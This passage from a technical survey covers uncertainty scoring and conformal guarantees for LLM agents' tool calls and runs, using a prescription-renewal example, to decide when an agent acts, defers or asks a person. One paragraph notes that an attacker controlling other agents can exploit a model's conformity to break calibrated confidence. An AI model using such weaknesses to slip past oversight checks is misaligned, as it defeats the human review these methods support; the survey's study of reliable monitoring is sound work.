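*MedBayes-Lite* (2025) counts confident errors on high-severity questions, but it identifies those questions by keywords such as drug names and doses. These keywords reflect a question's topic, which only weakly indicates how much harm a particular wrong answer would do.

In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 169 radiology questions to 34 models and measured how far the models agreed with each other, a kind of consistency score. Stronger agreement was associated with more correct answers. Clinicians rated 72% of 572 wrong outputs as moderately or highly severe, but their agreement with each other was 0.02 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. Because the severity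 ratings are so unreliable, the data can't show whether agreement between models is a better or worse guide to severe errors than to other errors.

A stronger test would need reliable grades for individual claims in long answers. The VetScore dataset is a promising start, since experts judged 4,068 claims for both support and potential harm. Researchers could run existing claim scorers on those claims and calculate a separate AUROC for each harm grade.

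## Scores on single actions

In the second of the four prescription failures, the chart summary correctly gives 10 mg, but the order to the pharmacy is for 40 mg. Claim scores can't catch this, because every claim in the summary may be true. An overseer needs a score on the tool call before the software executes it.

Scoring a single action involves three choices. An agent usually writes some reasoning before it makes a call, so a developer must choose whether to score the reasoning or the call. A call has a tool name and several arguments, which can share one score or have one each. If the score is based on agreement between samples, the developer must also decide when two calls count as the same action.

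### Reasoning text or action text

The call that places an order might take 30 tokens, and the reasoning before it 300. The reasoning may show doubt, but the model could also have worded much of it differently. The model has less choice of wording in the call, but it writes the call after the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so I will order 40 mg", the model will probably give the "40" in the call a probability near 1, however close the decision was.

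*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning text with the action text. An agent running on the open model Qwen3-80B attempted 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. At each step, one model call produced the reasoning and a second the action, which had to be exactly one line from a list of available commands. GPT-5.2 then labelled 1,555 of the 2,411 steps correct and the other 856 incorrect. The table gives the AUROC of three token-based scores against those labels.

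| Score | Action text | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 |
| Sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.682 |

Action text did better on all three, but the gap almost disappeared with sequence probability. Sequence probability falls as text gets longer, so it may partly reflect longer reasoning at steps where the agent is stuck. Semantic entropy over sampled actions reached 0.665. The commands come from a fixed list, so it has little variation in wording to remove.

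These figures show how well the scores match GPT-5.2's label for each step. Its instructions were to accept any reasonable attempt to find or use a relevant object, and to reject repetition, wandering and handling irrelevant objects. They did not mention damage. A judge with similar instructions would probably reject the duplicate lisinopril order as a repetition but accept the 40 mg order, because sending an order is the logical next step. The paper also does not compare these labels with human ones.

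Piatrashyn and colleagues then used the action scores to have a larger model choose the action whenever the smaller model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, which they set to give about five deferrals per run. On 400 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-80B alone succeeded 68% of the time and GPT-5.2 alone 78%. With perplexity as the score, the combination succeeded 81% of the time. It made about 15% as many calls to GPT-5.2 as running GPT-5.2 alone, and cost $16 instead of $45.

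However, deferring at random about as often gave a success rate of 77%. Most of the improvement therefore came from occasionally consulting GPT-5.2, and the uncertainty score added about four percentage points. In MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent must find a key and open a door, the combination reached 95%, compared with 93% for random deferral and 99% for GPT-5.2 alone, so the saving there came with some loss of performance.

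### Tool names and arguments

ALFWorld commands are short phrases, but most tool calls, such as `send_order(drug="lisinopril", dose_mg=40, quantity=90)`, have a name and a set of arguments. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues tested scores on such calls in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026). They used eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters and a public set of requests, each with a reference call that defines the correct answer. They left out the roughly 3% of outputs that an interpreter couldn't parse, because these couldn't run and so couldn't do irreversible damage.

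On all requests that the available tools could serve, sequence probability had an average AUROC of 0.76, and semantic entropy from ten samples had 0.72. Sampling adds little here because the required format leaves the model few options. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 on ordinary factual questions, and the remaining uncertainty was concentrated in a few tokens. In one wrong call, the model added an argument that didn't belong, `year=1882`. The samples all had the same meaning as the wrong call, so semantic entropy didn't detect the error, but the token's slightly lower probability reduced the sequence probability. Semantic entropy matched sequence probability when Ye and colleagues drew 30 samples or made the sampling more random, but that takes 10 to 30 times as much computation.

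They also tried scoring only the tokens that determine whether to make a call, which tool to use, which arguments to include, what values to give them and how many calls to make. This leaves out tokens such as equals signs and the predictable remainder of a tool's name. The change raised the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.78, which was not a statistically significant gain, but it improved calibration, cutting a smoothed version of ECE from 0.147 to 0.091.

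One score for the whole call does not show which argument is doubtful. Suppose the model gives the drug a probability of 0.99, the dose 0.60 and the quantity 0.97. Their product is 0.58, but a pharmacist would learn more from seeing the 0.60 next to the dose. Multiplying is valid within a call because each probability is conditioned on the text before it, which is not generally true of confidence scores for separate actions. Ye and colleagues scored whole calls, so their results don't show how well separate scores would find the wrong argument.

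Raw sequence probability is also an unreliable estimate of how often a call is right. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) reports smoothed calibration errors of 0.18 to 0.31 for three small Llama 3 models, even with formatting tokens left out. The paper's method decodes a provisional version of the call from each layer of the model and measures its similarity to the final call. A small classifier then combines these similarities with the raw probability. The most useful version of the method had calibration errors of 0.03 to 0.04.

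To measure usefulness, they gave a correct call 1 point, a wrong call −c points and no call 0 points. If confidence is calibrated, the software should execute a call only when

$$\text{confidence} > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If a wrong call loses nine times as many points as a correct one gains, the threshold is 0.9. At that threshold, an agent relying on the raw probabilities of Llama3-8B lost an average of 0.32 points per request. With the classifier it gained 0.02 points, barely more than an agent that never calls a tool. Better calibration prevented the losses, but the agent could not use the scores to identify many calls that were safe enough to execute.

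This calculation also assigns the same penalty to every wrong call, although some calls do far more harm than others. In an example from Subramani and colleagues, a question about Serena Williams leads to a lookup for Venus Williams, which only misinforms the user. But a request to remove a file called slash.txt could lead to a command that deletes the user's entire file system.

### When two calls are the same action

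Consistency scores depend on which sampled calls count as agreeing. The table applies three possible rules to pairs of pharmacy orders and compares the results with the orders' effects. A syntax tree is the parsed structure of a call, in which spacing and the order of named arguments do not matter.

| Pair of orders | Same tool name? | Same text? | Same syntax tree? | Same effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
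| Identical arguments in a different order | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "lisinopril" and "Zestril", a brand of lisinopril | Yes | No | No | Yes, if either product is acceptable |
| 5 mg and 50 mg | Yes | No | No | No |
| One order, and the same order sent again | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Ye and colleagues found that grouping calls by syntax tree instead of exact text raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.72 to 0.74. Grouping them with an entailment model, the usual method for sampled answers, worked much worse than grouping by exact text. The researchers conclude that entailment between sentences is the wrong test for structured output.

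Matching by effect requires domain knowledge. Software could convert brand names to a standard drug code and doses to milligrams per day before comparing two orders. It could also run both orders in a test copy of the pharmacy system and compare the resulting records. Handling the repeated order requires a method that tracks earlier actions.

Even with a perfect rule for deciding which actions are equivalent, semantic entropy would treat all differences alike. If seven of ten samples order 5 mg in the morning, the entropy is the same whether the other three order 50 mg in the morning or 5 mg in the evening. An overseer could distinguish the two cases by grading the harm of making one call in place of the other, much as clinicians grade the harm of a false claim.

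### Agreement between runs in the same state

When an agent repeats a whole task, its runs soon diverge, so the third action in one run may respond to a different situation from the third action in another. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares actions only between runs that reached the same state. A state combines the situation in the environment with what the agent has already done or found out. In AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate simulated apps through code, the state consists of the changes the agent has made and the information it has read.

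The software runs the task k times from the same starting point and merges equivalent states. For each state v that at least two runs reached, it calculates the share of pairs of runs that took the same action:

$$S_v = \frac{1}{\binom{n_v}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\bigl[a_i(v) = a_j(v)\bigr]$$

Here n_v is the number of runs that reached v, and a_i(v) is the action run i took there, or its last one if it came back. The bracketed term is 1 if the tool name and arguments both match, and 0 otherwise. A state that only one run reached scores 0. The score for the task weights each state by its number of runs and divides by the total number of actions, with T_i for the number in run i:

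$$S_G = \frac{\sum_v n_v S_v}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i}$$

Suppose ten runs of the renewal agent all read the record, check for interactions and write the same summary, but then seven order 10 mg and three order 40 mg. The first three states score 1. At the fourth, 24 of the 45 pairs of runs agree, so the state scores 0.53. The task score is (10 + 10 + 10 + 5.3)/40 = 0.88, which mostly hides the disagreement about the dose that is visible in the fourth state's score.

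The example depends on the summaries being identical. If each were worded differently, exact matching would count them as ten different actions. Each summary would also change the chart in its own way, so the runs would probably be in ten different states, and the software would never compare the orders.

Ma and colleagues tested the task score with GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, using ten runs per task. They counted a task as successful if at least half of its runs succeeded. Besides ALFWorld and AppWorld, they used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

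| Score | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement by state, names and arguments | 0.930 | 0.831 | 0.673 | 0.811 |
| Agreement by state, names only | 0.879 | 0.837 | 0.667 | 0.794 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.857 | 0.797 | 0.653 | 0.769 |
| Entropy over exact action sequences | 0.754 | 0.504 | 0.637 | 0.632 |

Entropy over exact sequences did about as well as chance on AppWorld. Runs averaged 16 to 28 actions, depending on the model, and a single extra lookup makes two sequences different. If two 28-step runs had an independent 0.9 chance of agreeing at each step, they would match at every step only about 5% of the time. When all ten runs differ on most tasks, the entropy can't rank those tasks, just as semantic entropy can't rank questions whose long answers all differ.

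Ignoring the arguments hurt results most on ALFWorld, where between 41% and 60% of actions were "go to" commands, whose argument gives the destination. On AppWorld, matching names alone worked slightly better. The agents used 173 to 227 different functions, whose names already convey much of what an action does, and strict matching may penalise trivial differences in arguments. But this small advantage doesn't justify ignoring arguments when a mistake in one could be dangerous. When only names are compared, the ten renewal runs agree perfectly and score 1, although three of them order four times the correct dose.

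The AUROCs also apply only to whole tasks. Ma and colleagues illustrate the state scores but do not test whether low agreement at a state identifies a wrong action. In their ALFWorld example, five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, so the starting state scored only 0.44, yet all ten runs succeeded. On WebShop, by contrast, some tasks had high consistency but failed in every run. Ma and colleagues warn against authorising consequential actions based on consistency alone.

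Another obstacle is that the method needs complete runs. Repeating a task ten times is harmless in a simulator but could produce ten orders at a real pharmacy.

### Whether to call a tool at all

An agent can also err by making a needless call or omitting a necessary one. Ye and colleagues tested needless calls by adding requests that the available tool could not serve. When they mixed the calls that models made anyway with ordinary calls, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.78, so it can help flag needless calls. It cannot help if the renewal agent skips the interaction check, because there is no call to score.

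Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared models' decisions about using a tool with what would have happened had they decided otherwise. Seven models did each task three ways: without the tool, required to use it, and free to choose. When GPT-5.5 had to describe people and things mentioned in real chat logs, its factual score was 0.85 without web search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it could choose. Ideal choices would have given 0.94. GPT-5.5 searched in 32% of cases, close to the ideal 39%, but it often searched when it didn't need to and failed to search when it did.

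A needless search can make an answer worse. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44% of the answers that had been inadequate without it, but lowered the score of 32% of those that had been good. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal states. For most of the open models, these classifiers predicted the need for a tool better than the model's own statements did. Predicting whether the tool would help was much harder, since that also depends on what the tool returns.

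*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) describes two opposite errors of confidence. Models underestimate their own knowledge, so they call tools too often, but they then trust the tools' output almost completely. The paper attributes part of the overuse to training that rewards correct answers without penalizing tool calls.

Lin and colleagues recommend separate calibration and thresholds for the decision to call a tool and for the final answer, because mistakes in the two have different consequences. The advice is sensible, but some of the evidence they cite does not support it directly. They cite *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) as showing that confidence in tool calls and confidence in final answers are miscalibrated in different directions. But *The Confidence Dichotomy* measured only confidence in final answers, and found that a tool's effect on that confidence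 depends on the type of tool.

Xuan and colleagues distinguish evidence tools, such as web search, from verification tools, such as a program that runs code. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, when prompted to use tools, and after training to use tools. The table gives its average stated confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three settings.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
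|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (general knowledge) | Web search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | Web search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search usually returns something whether or not it answers the question. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the subject changed along with the tool. The benefit of verification tools was also limited, since even the lowest confidence figure with the code tool was 0.87, for answers that were all wrong.

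Training can reduce the overconfidence. Xuan and colleagues added a reward that rises with confidence in correct answers and falls with confidence in wrong ones. On NQ, this cut the search agent's ECE from 0.53 to 0.30 and raised its accuracy from 43% to 46%. An ECE of 0.30 is still far too high to treat the agent's stated confidence as a probability.

The patient record in the renewal example works as an evidence tool. It returns an entry even if the entry is out of date, so reading it could make the agent more confident in an outdated dose. The pharmacy order fits neither category, because it is meant to change something, not to inform the agent. The pharmacy's system may confirm that the order arrived, but it may not return an error for the wrong dose, because 40 mg is a normal strength for lisinopril tablets.

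## Combining scores on parts into a probability for the whole

Suppose the renewal agent writes a longer summary with twenty claims, each with an estimated 0.98 chance of being true. If that estimate is accurate and errors in different claims are independent, we can multiply the chances to find the probability that the whole summary is correct. The product, 0.98²⁰, is about 0.67, so about one summary in three would contain an error.

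A small error in the claim scores can greatly change the product. If the claims in a 20-claim summary are true only 95% of the time, rather than 98%, the product is 0.36 rather than 0.67. Independence is harder to check. In 100 such summaries at the original accuracy of 98%, an average of 40 of the 2,000 claims will be false whether or not the errors are independent. Dependence affects only how those errors are spread over the summaries.

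| How the errors fall | Summaries with an error | Chance that a summary is fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| All together, for example because the agent opened the wrong patient's record | 2 | 0.98 |
| Independently | about 33 | 0.67 |
| Never two in one summary | 40 | 0.60 |

If each false claim does its own damage, the expected damage is the same in all three rows. If one false claim ruins the whole document, as an invented citation can ruin a court filing, the number of ruined documents ranges from 2 to 40. Chakrabarti found that errors in real text tend to cluster, so multiplying claim scores, even accurate ones, will often underestimate the probability that the whole text is correct.

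### Two steps that depend on one coin

The same problem arises with the steps of an agent's run. Lin and colleagues prove that calibrated step scores do not determine how reliable a run is. In their counterexample, an agent must succeed at two steps, and a single fair coin flip decides both. In one version, both steps succeed on heads. In the other, step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in either version, so a confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 1/4. But the run succeeds half the time in the first version and never in the second.

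For two steps, the correlation between their outcomes is the only missing piece. If p₁ and p₂ are the steps' success rates, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure), and ρ is the correlation, then

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.9 and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855, compared with 0.81 for the plain product. Whatever the correlation, this probability lies between 0.80 and 0.90, because the run can't be more reliable than either step and can't fail more often than the sum of the two failure rates. The possible error from ignoring dependence is therefore small for two reliable steps, but it grows with the number of steps.

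With three or more steps, each step's probability of success and the correlations between pairs don't determine the probability that all the steps succeed. Suppose the first two steps each succeed if their own fair coin lands heads, and the third succeeds only if the two coins match. Every pair of steps is uncorrelated, and all three succeed a quarter of the time. If the third step instead succeeds only when the coins differ, every pair is still uncorrelated, but the three never succeed together. Multiplying the three steps' probabilities gives 1/8 in both cases.

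### Multiplying conditional rates

A product can still be exact if it uses different numbers. Let Y_t be 1 if step t succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let λ_t be the chance that step t fails given that every earlier step succeeded. The probability R that all T steps succeed is then

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \lambda_t), \qquad \lambda_t = P(Y_t = 0 \mid Y_1 = \dots = Y_{t-1} = 1)$$

The chain rule gives the probability that every step succeeds as the product of each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. It holds for any kind of dependence. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, step 2 succeeds 95% of the time after a successful step 1, so the probability that both succeed is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Token probabilities multiply exactly because each is conditional on the tokens before it.

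Small risks add up quickly over many steps. If every step has a conditional failure rate of 1%, a run of fifty steps succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. To succeed 95% of the time, the agent would need a failure rate of about 0.1% per step.

These rates are hard to estimate because only runs without an earlier failure provide evidence about λ_t, and such runs become scarce at later steps. With a failure rate of 10% per step, about 135 of 1,000 recorded runs would reach step 20 without a failure. Methods such as SAUP and UProp instead try to model how uncertainty passes from one step to the next.

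### Repaired failures and doomed successes

R is the chance that no step fails. It equals the run's chance of success only if one failed step always ruins the run and a run with no failed steps always succeeds. Lin and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but it often doesn't hold for agents. If the renewal agent mistypes a patient number, gets an error message and tries again, the step failed but the run is fine. The duplicate order violates the assumption in the opposite direction, because every step looks successful but the run does harm.

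One way to avoid the problem is to count step t as successful only if the run can still succeed after it. A corrected typing error then doesn't lower the product, and the second lisinopril order counts as a failure because nothing the agent does afterwards can make the run succeed. This definition also removes the coin counterexample. In the version where the steps succeed on opposite sides of the coin, the run can never succeed after step 1, so the calibrated confidence for step 1 is zero instead of 1/2, which gives the correct product.

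However, nobody can observe this kind of success at the time of the step. After the time-out message, the renewal agent does not know whether the first order went through, so it can't tell whether a second one would fix the problem or do serious harm. Researchers can restart a simulator from the same point many times and count how often the run succeeds, but they can't do this at a real pharmacy. Lin and colleagues point out that estimating these labels is the same problem as estimating the reliability of the whole run, so the new definition does not remove the difficulty.

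### How much real steps depend on each other

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence on ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores. An agent running on Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of 134 games, with up to 50 steps in each. A built-in expert planner calculated how many steps remained to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it did not increase that number.

Multiplying the step success rates consistently underestimated the share of runs with no wrong step. After 20 steps the product was 0.490, while 0.622 of the runs that had lasted that long had no wrong step. After 50 steps the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. Positive dependence between steps would produce this gap, since runs that have gone well so far tend to keep going well.

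The size of the effect depends heavily on how the steps are labelled. When only repeats of the same game were compared, to exclude differences in difficulty, Qwen's correlation between getting a step right and having made no earlier mistake was 0.035 under the lenient label above, but 0.395 when a step had to bring the agent closer to the goal. For Llama-3.1-8B the correlations were 0.021, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.265. With all games pooled, Qwen's correlation under the lenient label was 0.079, so a good part of the apparent dependence in the pooled data may just reflect that some games are harder than others.

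These results also show a gap between avoiding wrong steps and completing the task. After the first wrong step, the Qwen agent got back to its earlier distance from the goal in about 60% of cases but completed the task in only 10%, often because the repair had used up too many steps. The published counts also imply that roughly a fifth of the runs with no wrong step failed. This can happen because the lenient label accepts steps that achieve nothing, and an agent can keep taking them until the step budget runs out.

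A second experiment suggests that dependence is often the smaller problem. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions, where a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The questions were either mathematics or trivia, and the model answered them either in one conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains in each of the four conditions. Errors were detectably correlated only for mathematics questions in one conversation, at 0.089. This evidence is weak because the correlation is barely distinguishable from zero and was one of four tested. The table breaks down the results for that condition.

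| Estimate of the chance that all four answers are right | Value |
|---|---|
| Average product of the model's stated confidences | 0.840 |
| Product of its actual accuracies | 0.372 |
| Actual share of chains with four right answers | 0.420 |

Overconfidence raised the estimate by 0.468. Ignoring the dependence between questions lowered it by 0.048, about a tenth as much. The questions were unrelated by design, so steps in a real agent will usually depend on each other more than these questions did. But if a developer's product of step scores is far too high, overconfident scores are a more likely cause than dependence.

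In the same experiment, a simple statistical model did much better than the product, cutting the expected calibration error for chains from 0.36–0.53 to 0.04–0.18. The model used five summaries of the stated confidences, such as their average and minimum, to predict whether the whole chain was right. It did not account for dependence between the steps, but it worked because it was trained on chains labelled as right or wrong as a whole.

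### Conformal prediction and the unit of the guarantee

Conformal prediction also uses labelled examples of the whole. Instead of estimating a probability for each case, it chooses how strict a rule must be to reach a set success rate:

1. Collect n past cases and establish the right answer for each.
2. For each case, find the lowest strictness r at which the rule would have given an acceptable result.
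3. Sort these values and use the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ for new cases, where α is the failure rate that the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 past cases and α = 0.1, the rule uses the 90th value. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, its own required strictness is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the rule is strict enough. Writing q̂ for the chosen value, and assuming no ties,

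$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P(r_{n+1} \le \hat{q}) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The argument doesn't require accurate confidence scores or any assumption about how errors within a case depend on each other. Worse scores lead to a stricter rule. The developer chooses the unit of the guarantee by choosing what counts as a case. The guarantee is that 90% of claims will be right if each case is a claim, or 90% of summaries if each case is a whole summary.

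Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied this to long answers in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their rule deletes every claim whose confidence is below a threshold, and a case succeeds if all the remaining claims are true. In the five-claim prescription summary, the wrong dose had a confidence of 0.3, so any threshold above 0.3 would have been strict enough. Suppose the 90th of 99 such thresholds is 0.7. The software would then delete every claim below 0.7 from new summaries, and at least 90% of the shortened summaries would contain no false claim. In the prescription summary, it would delete the wrong dose and also the true claim about blood pressure, which scored 0.6.

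The researchers tested the method on 50 requests from each of three datasets. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers checked the claims by hand. They scored confidence in each claim by counting how many times it appeared in five further answers. Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of errors. The method raised that share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only a tenth of the claims.

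The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other, the success rate had a standard deviation of about 0.09. Some of this variation comes from having only 25 test answers, but a hospital that calibrated on 25 summaries could easily miss its target. The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of request, so a 90% success rate overall could mean 97% for common drugs and 60% for rare ones.

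The guarantee still holds when a model repeats an error in every sample, but meeting it requires deleting more claims. If more than 10% of the calibration summaries contained a false claim with perfect confidence, reaching 90% would require deleting every claim. An empty summary counts as a success because it contains nothing false. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover omissions such as the missing allergy, and the deletions can create new ones.

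### Claims that rest on other claims

Deleting claims one by one can also leave the remaining claims without support. If the summary states "Her dose is 40 mg" and then "This is within the usual range", deleting the first sentence leaves "This" with nothing to refer to. The problem is worse in reasoning, where most steps use an earlier one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the earlier method deleted an equation from a solution about points on a line, even though the next step used that equation.

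They therefore changed what counts as success. An answer is coherently factual if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims rely on which. For each threshold, the software deletes the doubtful claims and every claim that relies on them. Calibration works as before, except that a case counts as successful only if the remaining answer is coherently factual.

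On competition mathematics, 90% of the filtered answers were coherently factual, and they kept close to 80% of the original claims. The older method missed its targets under this stricter definition. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the filtered answers back to the model to complete. With the target set at 95%, completing coherent fragments reduced the error rate from 28% to 10%, while completing fragments from the older method reduced it only to 26%.

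The method requires text with a logical order. On biographies, it produced nonsensical graphs with loops, and GPT-4o handled long arguments poorly. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) extends the approach to scientific text. A patient summary probably falls between a biography and a scientific text. Most of its claims come straight from the record, but a statement like "no interactions" depends on the list of medicines being right.

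### Guarantees for whole plans

An agent's plan raises a further difficulty because each action changes what the agent sees next. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a system called KnowNo. At each step, a language model proposes four possible next actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. Every option above a threshold goes into a set. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

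To set the threshold, Ren and colleagues treat a whole plan as one case and score it by its weakest step:

$$\hat{f}(\text{plan}) = \min_{t} \hat{f}(\text{correct action at step } t)$$

If the model gave the correct actions in a four-step plan probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.85, the plan's score is the lowest of these, 0.40. With 99 calibration plans and a target of 90%, the threshold is the tenth lowest score. The robot can apply the same threshold at every step without seeing the rest of the plan, because the lowest probability clears a threshold exactly when all of them do. In the calibration plans, each action's probability is conditional on the earlier actions being correct, as in the chain rule. During a real run, the person's help keeps that condition true.

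In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted food items on a table, with a target success rate of 75%. It chose a correct plan in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%. Without help, it completed the task in 38%. But the robot asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, so the guarantee depended more on frequent supervision than on a reliable model. These tests used PaLM 2, which is an old model. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, replacing PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 left the rate of correct plans about the same but raised the share of cases needing help from 67% to 86%. By the same reasoning, a better model than PaLM 2 should ask for help less often.

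The guarantee also assumes that people give correct answers, that the text describes the surroundings accurately, and that the robot can physically do what it chooses. If the method were applied to prescriptions, the agent would ask a pharmacist whenever both 10 mg and 40 mg cleared the threshold. If the pharmacist approved the wrong dose out of habit, the guarantee would not hold, even if the calibration was correct.

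### When nobody can calibrate the whole

Sometimes different companies supply the parts of a system, and each part comes with its own guarantee. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies how to combine these guarantees. If each of K steps fails at most a share α of the time, the whole run can fail up to Kα of the time, or 30% for three steps at 10%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, limits each step's failure rate to α/K. This always keeps the run's failure rate within α, but it causes each step to refer many more cases to people than necessary.

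Positive dependence makes the true failure rate lower than this bound, because fewer runs fail when failures occur together. But when two safety checks cover the same action, positive dependence raises the probability of harm, because harm requires both to fail. Li tested six open models on two datasets, using a two-step system that classified network traffic and then identified the type of attack. The correlation between errors at the two steps averaged 0.30. It arose because some cases were hard at both steps, not because one model did both jobs.

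Auditing both steps together produced a bound 13.7% tighter than the Bonferroni bound, while combining separate certificates with a limit on their overlap improved on it by only 0.6%. A developer who can record complete runs should therefore calibrate on them.

### What exchangeability demands

All of these guarantees assume that past and new cases are exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. If someone shuffled 99 past renewals with the next one, no one should be able to tell from the cases which was new. Independent cases from a fixed source meet this condition.

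Steps within a run do not. The order matters, and the fourth step is a response to the third. Lin and colleagues warn that applying conformal prediction separately at each step therefore guarantees nothing about the run. Opoku and Banahene make the complete run the case, as KnowNo does with plans. In *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), they allow any dependence between the steps and require exchangeability only between runs. Their method gives each step a risk score S_j and combines them:

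$$S^{\text{run}} = 1 - \prod_{j}(1 - S_j)$$

This score is again the naive product, which does no harm here because the software uses it only to rank runs. Calibration determines what failure rate a given score implies. The system accepts runs that score below a threshold and stops or refers the rest. The threshold is the highest at which the number of accepted failures in calibration, plus one, is at most α(n + 1). With n = 199 past runs and α = 0.05, the threshold can allow nine accepted failures.

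This is an example of conformal risk control, which limits the average of any loss that stays between 0 and 1 and never rises as the rule gets stricter. The loss could therefore reflect harm by counting a wrong dose more heavily than a wrong age. *CORA* (2026) chooses a unit close to the harm by limiting the share of a phone-operating agent's executed actions that are harmful.

The failure rate also depends on which runs are counted in the denominator. Opoku and Banahene limit accepted failures as a share of all runs. If a system accepts half of its runs and 20% of those fail, this share is 10%, but a patient whose order went out faced a 20% risk. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) found such a gap in a synthetic test. An earlier method kept the risk over all cases at 4.2%, well below its 10% limit, but the error rate among the cases it acted on was 14.7%. The paper's own method controls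 the error rate among cases acted on and is designed to stay valid however long the system runs.

### When new runs stop resembling old ones

Runs may not be exchangeable with each other even when each is treated as one case. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists reasons they often aren't in deployed systems: users adapt to earlier responses, retrieval sources change, tools create feedback loops, and developers update the model. The renewal agent could itself cause such a change if the summaries it writes today become part of the records it reads in three months.

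When Li calibrated a traffic classifier on one dataset and used it on another, its sets of possible answers never included the right answer, even where the classifier's top choice was right in up to 78% of cases. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, which an operator could notice without knowing any right answers.

One response is to give more weight to past runs that resemble the current one. Opoku and Banahene do this and also report the effective number of calibration runs,

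$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where w_i is the weight of run i. If only 20 of 500 past runs resemble the current one and share the weight equally, n_eff is 20, and an operator should distrust the threshold. Weighting can also make a system useless. In the tests in *Conformal Selective Acting*, a method that reweights cases for changes in the mix of inputs achieved zero risk by refusing everything.

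Weighting by the type of request can't help if the requests stay the same but the model's behaviour changes. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes this problem in systems with several agents. A developer calibrates a model on questions it answers alone, then deploys it where it also reads other agents' answers. The model tends to conform to them, so even on the same questions, its confidence scores no longer mean what they did in calibration. An attacker who controls some of the other agents can exploit this. Calibrating with the other agents present would help only while their behaviour stayed the same.

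Online methods instead make the threshold stricter after failures and more lenient after successes. Lin and colleagues consider them a promising basis for agents but note that nobody has yet studied applying them to agents, which is harder because the agent's own actions produce the changes the methods must adjust to. These methods also need prompt feedback. A pharmacy may learn within minutes that an order was a duplicate, but a wrong dose may go unnoticed for weeks while the agent could process hundreds of renewals at the old threshold.

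## Scores on a whole agent run

A confidence score for a whole run can be any number that tends to be higher for runs that succeed than for runs that fail. It does not have to be a product of step scores. Researchers have built such scores from token probabilities, signs of trouble in an agent's behaviour, repeated runs, and the model's own assessment of what it did.

### A formal model of a run

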